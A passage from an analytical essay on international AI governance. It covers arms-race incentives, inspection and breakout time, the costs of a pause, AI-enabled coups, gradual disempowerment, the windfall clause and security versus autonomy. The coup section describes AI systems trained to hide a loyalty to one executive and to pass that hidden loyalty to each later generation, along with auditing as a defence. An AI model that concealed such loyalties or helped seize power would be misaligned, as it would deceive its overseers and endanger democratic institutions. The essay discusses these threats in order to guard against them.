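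Both sides acknowledge some common interest. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the same summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He added that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump's remarks suggest that he didn't think failing to agree would be very dangerous, as Dafoe's condition requires both sides to think.

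Despite the leaders' warm manner, their governments did not trust each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers were already using. In 2018 Dafoe could describe relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races, but that description was much harder to justify by late 2026.

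Being cheated has probably also become more dangerous. Dafoe thinks a state can accept the risk if it would have plenty of warning, if the technology favours defence, or if nobody expects transformative abilities soon. But International Business Times notes that Anthropic's timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. That forecast could be wrong, but a government that took it seriously would be reluctant to stop work while a rival might be continuing in secret.

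### Four kinds of institution

States can try to restrain one another through norms, informal agreements, treaties or permanent institutions. Norms can arise without anyone signing anything, but Dafoe warns that they tend to be crude. He says cooperation often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and ends with institutions. The agreement on human control of military decisions is near the start of that path. He describes four institutions that could come later:

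- **A standards body** would define what counts as safe development. Dafoe considers it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states can't accuse one another of cheating until they agree on what cheating is.
- **An inspecting body** would also check compliance and rule on violations, and then authorise states to impose sanctions. His models are the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.
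- **An enforcing body** would have enough power of its own to make states comply.
- **A controlling body** would run the dangerous work itself. It would have a monopoly on advanced AI and be largely independent of the great powers. Dafoe compares it to the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed after the Second World War.

In the race model, a standards body alone changes very little, because the teams already know they are cutting corners. An inspecting body makes cheating less attractive. If a state expects to gain $200 billion by secretly breaking an agreement, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, sanctions would have to cost the state more than $400 billion to deter it.

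No sanction would be large enough to deter cheating that let a state dominate its rivals, so inspectors would have to catch it early. The "breakout time" is how long a state needs to get a decisive advantage after it starts to cheat. If the breakout time is six months, inspectors need two months to find the secret project, and other states need three months to agree on a response, there is a month to spare. If better tools shorten the breakout time to four months, the response comes a month too late. Faster AI research therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, even if neither side becomes more hostile.

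An enforcing body could respond faster because it would not have to wait for its members. A controlling body would replace the race with a single project, but it would concentrate enormous power in one organisation. Dafoe asks what could persuade great powers to accept either body, and how to keep such a body from becoming a tyranny.

Neither is likely soon, though history gives some reason not to dismiss them. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi studied earlier attempts at international control of powerful technology. They list lessons in slides published by the Future of Life Institute, including that radical proposals are possible and that scientists can play a crucial part in making cooperation work. They also list confusion, messy politics and ugly decisions that leaders excused as necessary.

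The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new international bodies to deal with AI, but too few governments are willing to join one. The global pact that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for in late 2026 rested on the single principle that humans must always control AI. Almost everyone can accept that principle, partly because it doesn't specify what anyone would have to stop doing.

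### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors who could determine how much computing power each side has, what it is using that power for, and whether its developers are following the safety rules.

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because advanced chips are physical objects and a few companies design most of them. But American export controls have shown that even chips are hard to track. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If inspectors could account for 95% of a stock that size, about 44,000 chips would still be missing, enough for a large training run.

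Counting the chips in a country also misses the ones its companies rent elsewhere. Chinese developers could use restricted chips in overseas data centres until a new American rule addressed this in November. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but determining what the chips are computing would remain an open problem in technical AI governance.

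An inspector who learns a developer's secrets could pass them to a rival, and fear of that is a good reason for a state to refuse inspections. Dafoe suggested in 2018 that cryptography might help. Some methods let people analyse encrypted data without decrypting it. In principle, a developer could use similar methods to prove that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit, while keeping its design secret. Dafoe also asked whether engineers could separate a system's goals from its capabilities, so that inspectors might examine the goals without learning how to copy the system.

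The race model also suggests that if inspectors revealed how close the competitors were but couldn't enforce any limits, they might make the leader hurry. An agreement should therefore show whether competitors are complying without revealing more about their capabilities than necessary.

Of the ideas companies have accepted for checking safety practices, Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most promising. Evaluators with an employee's access could see ignored warnings as well as test results, and OpenAI had failed to act on such warnings before the incident in July. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether the evaluators he favours are independent of his company. Governments could answer that objection by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves. The job is also getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that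 more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is becoming harder to understand.

Embedded evaluators are much less likely to work between countries. The United States is very unlikely to let Chinese officials work inside OpenAI, and China would be just as unwilling to admit Americans to its AI labs. An international agreement would probably have to rely on chips and cryptography, plus inspectors from neutral countries if both sides would accept them.

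### What slowing down would cost

Many people oppose slowing AI down at all. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Axios quotes him arguing that big developers can absorb fixed costs that the many firms making small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would bankrupt many start-ups. Lawmakers could exempt small models, though some safety researchers worry about those too, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

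The large companies' motives deserve suspicion, but a rule that helps the firms that proposed it can also protect the public. A better test than the companies' motives is whether Congress could get the same safety at a lower cost to small firms.

Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible, or that a six-month delay would not change the risk, would count only the 500,000 deaths.

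A pause might also create problems later. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they would have a large overhang of unused computing power when it ended, and progress could then be unusually sudden. Limiting chip purchases as well would avoid this, but would cost the companies and their suppliers much more.

In Washington, the most influential objection to slowing down is that a less careful country would take the lead. Suppose an American developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's system has a 20% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 11%. Slowing down might let the American developer reduce its system's risk to 6%, but raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 40%. The overall risk would then rise slightly to 11.6%.

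If the rival's chance of winning rose only to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 10.2%. At about 36%, a pause would leave the overall risk unchanged, so people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about a pause if they have different views of how far behind China is. An agreement that slowed both sides equally would keep the rival's chance at 10% and bring the overall risk down to 7.4%.

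## Who should control transformative AI and share in its gains?

Even if rival developers agreed to slow down and engineers learned to build AI systems that do exactly what their operators want, people would still have to decide who should operate these systems, who should receive the income from them, and what aims they should serve.

### How a ruler could manage without other people

Soldiers can limit a ruler by refusing to fire on a crowd, officials by refusing to carry out orders, and workers by refusing to work. Enough refusals will bring a government down. This gives ordinary people some power even in countries where they can't vote.

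Dafoe lists several technologies that could together remove this check. A person's search queries, emails, phone location and face on a camera can reveal much about what she does and whom she knows. Analysing such records for a whole population once took an enormous secret police force, whose members might have doubts, but AI could do it cheaply. A government could then identify the few people who hold an opposition group together, arrest them, and send the others messages designed to change their minds. If a crowd gathered anyway, the government could use autonomous weapons against it without any soldier's consent.

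Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

A robot army would obey whomever its designers trained it to obey. Suppose a government that fears a rival power rushes to replace soldiers with robots, and engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order to close the legislature. Citizens could strike, but a general strike would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The head of state could later replace even the people who had helped with the takeover.

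The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose company has replaced its engineers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation loyal to him personally and to hide it. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until the company supplied a version to the army. Testing the systems only when the army buys them might be several generations too late. In 2025, hiding a loyalty took a lot of technical work and the results were easy to discover, but Forethought expects automated AI research to make hiding one much easier.

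Someone might be able to seize power even if the army didn't use robots. If a few executives or officials had sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning and designing weapons, they could secretly build a force of their own. They could also use the AI's political advice to win elections and dismantle checks on their power from within. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

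These scenarios all depend on AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published the report, and several also require armies and governments to hand over much of their work to it. A country that kept human crews in charge of its weapons would close off the most direct routes. The 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of major military actions is a small step in that direction.

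A would-be dictator could also remove the safeguards that Forethought recommends, which include dividing control of military AI among several officials, buying it from several companies and letting independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Forethought acknowledges this in its report but gives reasons the safeguards might still help. A president can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also never attempt a coup unless they had an easy opportunity.

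Some of the safeguards conflict with other kinds of safety. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal. The AI's judgement would then replace the soldier's conscience, which would be dangerous if its values were slightly wrong, because it could also disobey for bad reasons.

Forethought also wants companies to share powerful capabilities with many independent groups, which would make theft and misuse easier. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees reportedly considered their companies' best internal models unsafe to release. If they were right, reasonable caution about misuse was already concentrating access in a few hands by late 2026.

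### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route in which nobody has to seize power. It starts from the two ways people keep economies and governments working roughly in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that states and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and customers, so they have reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

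AI could weaken both through a series of ordinary decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outcompete one that waits for its managers to decide. As workers lose income, their spending has less effect on what companies produce. Young people stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes replacing them more attractive. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it loses a practical reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and is often less responsive to its citizens.

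People might try to use the government to protect their place in the economy. But AI companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, so a loss in one area would make it harder to defend the others.

People could become richer than ever while making a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, some of whose cultures now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would be unable to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy.

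Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual human disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people's ability to interpret what is happening to them and fight back. He points out that a rumour can make a sound bank fail, because customers act on what they believe. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs might organise against it long before it could. He calls a social rupture caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity". Such a rupture could itself do great damage, but its possibility makes a gradual, unresisted loss of human power less likely.

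Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. The polls and the bills in Congress show that people noticed the danger, but lawmakers were slow to agree on a final bill, which is the kind of coordination failure that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The comparison with oil states is also less discouraging than it looks. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remains a strong democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. So people can keep their rights after they stop being economically useful. But pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because their governments still depend on millions of other people who work.

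*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a simulation in which human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. The simulation is very weak evidence about the real pace of decline. More usefully, Sahoo suggests requiring people to deliberate over some important decisions even when AI is faster, because institutions lose the skill if they never use it.

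### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

Dafoe also considers the opposite possibility. A personal AI adviser could explain a tax bill to a voter in minutes and tell her which candidates shared her views. Translation software could help people organise across languages. AI could also help scattered supporters of a neglected cause, such as third-party voters, find one another. Surveillance has better uses too. Cryptography might let police search encrypted data for evidence of a crime without reading everything else, and cameras could record what officials do.

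In 2018 Dafoe thought that really useful AI political advisers might need something close to AGI and so arrive fairly late. The order of development looks more favourable to citizens than he expected, since chatbots that can explain legislation were in wide use by 2026, while armies still consisted mostly of people. But a citizen's AI adviser usually runs on a company's computers, so the company or a government could monitor its conversations or alter its advice, and the user might never know.

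Better organisation also works only while citizens have something to withhold. Software that helps a million workers strike together gives them a great deal of power if the strike can halt an economy, but very little if AI can do their jobs. Citizens who want lasting protections should therefore bargain for them before automation goes far.

### Why a falling labour share widens inequality

Because capital is distributed much more unequally than wages, a shift of income from workers to owners widens inequality even if ownership stays the same.

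In a hypothetical country, ten households earn equal wages and have a total income of $1 million. The richest household owns 64% of the capital, and each of the others owns 4%. The table shows what happens if labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20% while total income stays the same.

| Household | Labour receives 60% | Labour receives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The richest household | $316,000 | $532,000 |
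| Each of the other nine | $76,000 | $52,000 |

The richest household's income goes from about four times that of its neighbours to about ten times. If AI also made the country more productive, the other nine households could still end up with more than before, but total income would have to rise by about 46% just to return them to $76,000. The income of a household that owned no capital would drop from $60,000 to $20,000, and total income would have to triple to make up the difference.

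If all ten households owned equal amounts of capital, each would receive $100,000 whatever labour's share was. The harm comes from unequal ownership combined with a falling labour share, so governments could respond by spreading ownership as well as by taxing and redistributing income.

The inequality might also last longer than it does today. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) explains that parents can leave capital to their children much more easily than talent or skill. Medicine that greatly extended life could add to the effect by letting owners keep their fortunes indefinitely.

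### Promises made before anyone has won

Dafoe suggests that people might find it easier to agree now on sharing future wealth than to redistribute it later. They care less about money decades away than about money today, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already very rich. Nobody knows who the winners will be, so a promise to share also works like insurance, in which a country agrees to give up part of its gains if it wins in exchange for a guaranteed share if it loses.

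Bostrom and colleagues extend this reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. This gives them a selfish reason to support rights that no winner could take away.

The windfall clause is a proposal that an AI developer commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, for instance more than 1% of the world's output. The developer would owe nothing below that threshold, so the commitment wouldn't interfere with its ordinary business.

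Suppose a company promises to give away half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion, and thinks it has a 1% chance of making $3 trillion in a single year, twenty years from now. It would owe $1 trillion for that year, but because the chance is only 1%, the expected payment is $10 billion. Discounted at 5% a year, that is about $3.8 billion today. If the company waited until it had made the profit before offering the same share, the offer would cost the full $1 trillion, and its shareholders would probably fight hard against it.

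The main weakness of a pledge by AI developers to share their profits is enforcement. A company with $3 trillion in yearly profit could afford to lobby for a change in the law, move abroad or refuse to pay. A government might also take over the company and ignore the company's pledge. Developers who don't know who will win have reason to make the pledge as insurance against losing, but that reason weakens for the few who pull ahead. Governments could raise the same money through taxes, but then people in other countries would depend on whichever state taxed the winner to share the money with them.

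A windfall clause also shares money but not control. People who lived on a company's donations could not threaten to strike if the payments stopped. They would be richer than without the clause, but could still be disempowered in the sense Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What should policy aim for?

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about how to use superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing a side by asking how the prospect should change people's existing priorities. For example, if someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today, what weight *f*(*X*) should she give it under the special circumstances of superintelligence? A socialist and a libertarian would start from very different values of *X*, but the same facts might move both in the same direction. They compare this approach to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point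 showing which way to move from there.

The paper calls the resulting aims "desiderata", meaning qualities that a good policy should have. It assumes superintelligence for the sake of argument and doesn't try to show that it is likely.

| Area | What would be unusual | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous possible gains and a real danger of extinction | Progress fast enough to help people now alive, together with safety research and caution |
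| Efficiency | Rivals may fail to cooperate, and institutions may fail to keep up | A way to stabilise the world if catastrophe would otherwise follow, and order during rapid change |
| Allocation | Everyone shares the danger, and the winners are unknown | Some benefit for everyone, and protection against sudden upheavals in wealth and power |
| Allocation | Enough wealth to satisfy many aims cheaply | At least a little support for any aim to which people's main objection is cost |
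| Population | Digital minds that might suffer and could multiply quickly | Protection from mistreatment, and coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
| Process | Unfamiliar questions, rapid events and rules that stop working | Wisdom, technical understanding, quick decisions and adaptable laws |

The case for universal benefit is based on fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger if a laboratory elsewhere built a superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues argue that she should therefore share the gains if it went well.

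One proposal for sharing the gains rests on a scenario in which the world economy is so large that 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years. At that pace, six doublings would take about 210 years, while at 30% growth a year they would take about 16. The proposal is therefore much more relevant to people who expect explosive growth.

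In a world this rich, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% could matter more than the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10%. The paper calls the aim of securing at least a little giving "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. For example, even a ruler who cared only slightly about animals could afford to end factory farming.

Other aims follow from things that AI might newly make possible. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, 100 of them doubling in number every day would outnumber a million human voters within two weeks. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit copying, or let anyone who could pay for enough copies win elections. Consent might also stop protecting people if an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a contract might then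 be valid only if the human party had their own capable AI adviser.

The method indicates which aims deserve more weight but not what to do when they conflict, as fast progress and caution often will. It is also less neutral than it first appears, because protecting people from sudden changes in wealth appeals most to those who already have some. The paper acknowledges that a random reshuffle of wealth would, ignoring the disruption, benefit the poor on average. It leaves concrete policies to later research.

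### Security against autonomy

The hardest conflict is between security and autonomy, two principles that Dafoe identifies as crucial. Security means preventing disasters, including those caused by misaligned AI, and autonomy means leaving people and countries free to run their own affairs. He thinks security may require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of every project and the power to shut any of them down. But an authority strong enough to do this could become a tyranny.

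The argument for central control is strongest if a single careless or malicious developer could cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that AI leads to the invention of a biological or other weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. Banning the weapon in 99 countries out of 100 wouldn't help much. One possible response the paper discusses is a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that can suppress any threat to its rule.

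If ten independent developers each have a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. Replacing them with a single project that has the same 2% risk would make the world safer as long as the project's chance of becoming an equally disastrous tyranny was below about 17%. If the risk were 0.5% for each developer and for the single project, that limit would fall to about 4%. People who favour one central project and people who favour many can therefore agree that both dangers are real but disagree about their size.

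The danger from a central authority also lasts as long as the authority does. A 1% chance of tyranny each year becomes a chance of about 63% over a century. Forethought adds that a ruler with loyal AI systems might never lose power, whereas human dictators eventually die and their supporters quarrel. It advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any such project.

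Having many AI developers is not enough to protect freedom. Several companies can check one another, but each might still be under the control of one powerful executive, and competition among them could produce the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A distributed system also needs common safety rules and a way to enforce them, which requires some of the central authority it was meant to avoid.

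A compromise is to centralise the power to stop dangerous work while dividing control over when that power is used. Dafoe points to the tools countries already use against tyranny, such as elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and federalism. A simple voting rule shows what dividing control can achieve. Suppose three bodies must decide whether to use an emergency power over AI. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of failing to approve action that is needed.

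| Approval required | Chance of approving an abuse | Chance of failing to act when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three approvals reduces both errors, while requiring all three makes abuse very unlikely but often prevents necessary action. These results assume the bodies make mistakes independently. If all three relied on the same company's AI for advice, a hidden loyalty in that AI could mislead them all at once, and the extra votes would add almost no protection.

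Someone must also decide when an emergency exists. Bostrom and colleagues would allow drastic measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow, but a leader who wanted more power would have a strong reason to claim that a catastrophe was coming. A court with its own technical experts could review the claim, and the emergency powers could expire after a few months unless the legislature renewed them. Both safeguards take time, so they would work much better in an emergency that developed over months than in one that developed over days.
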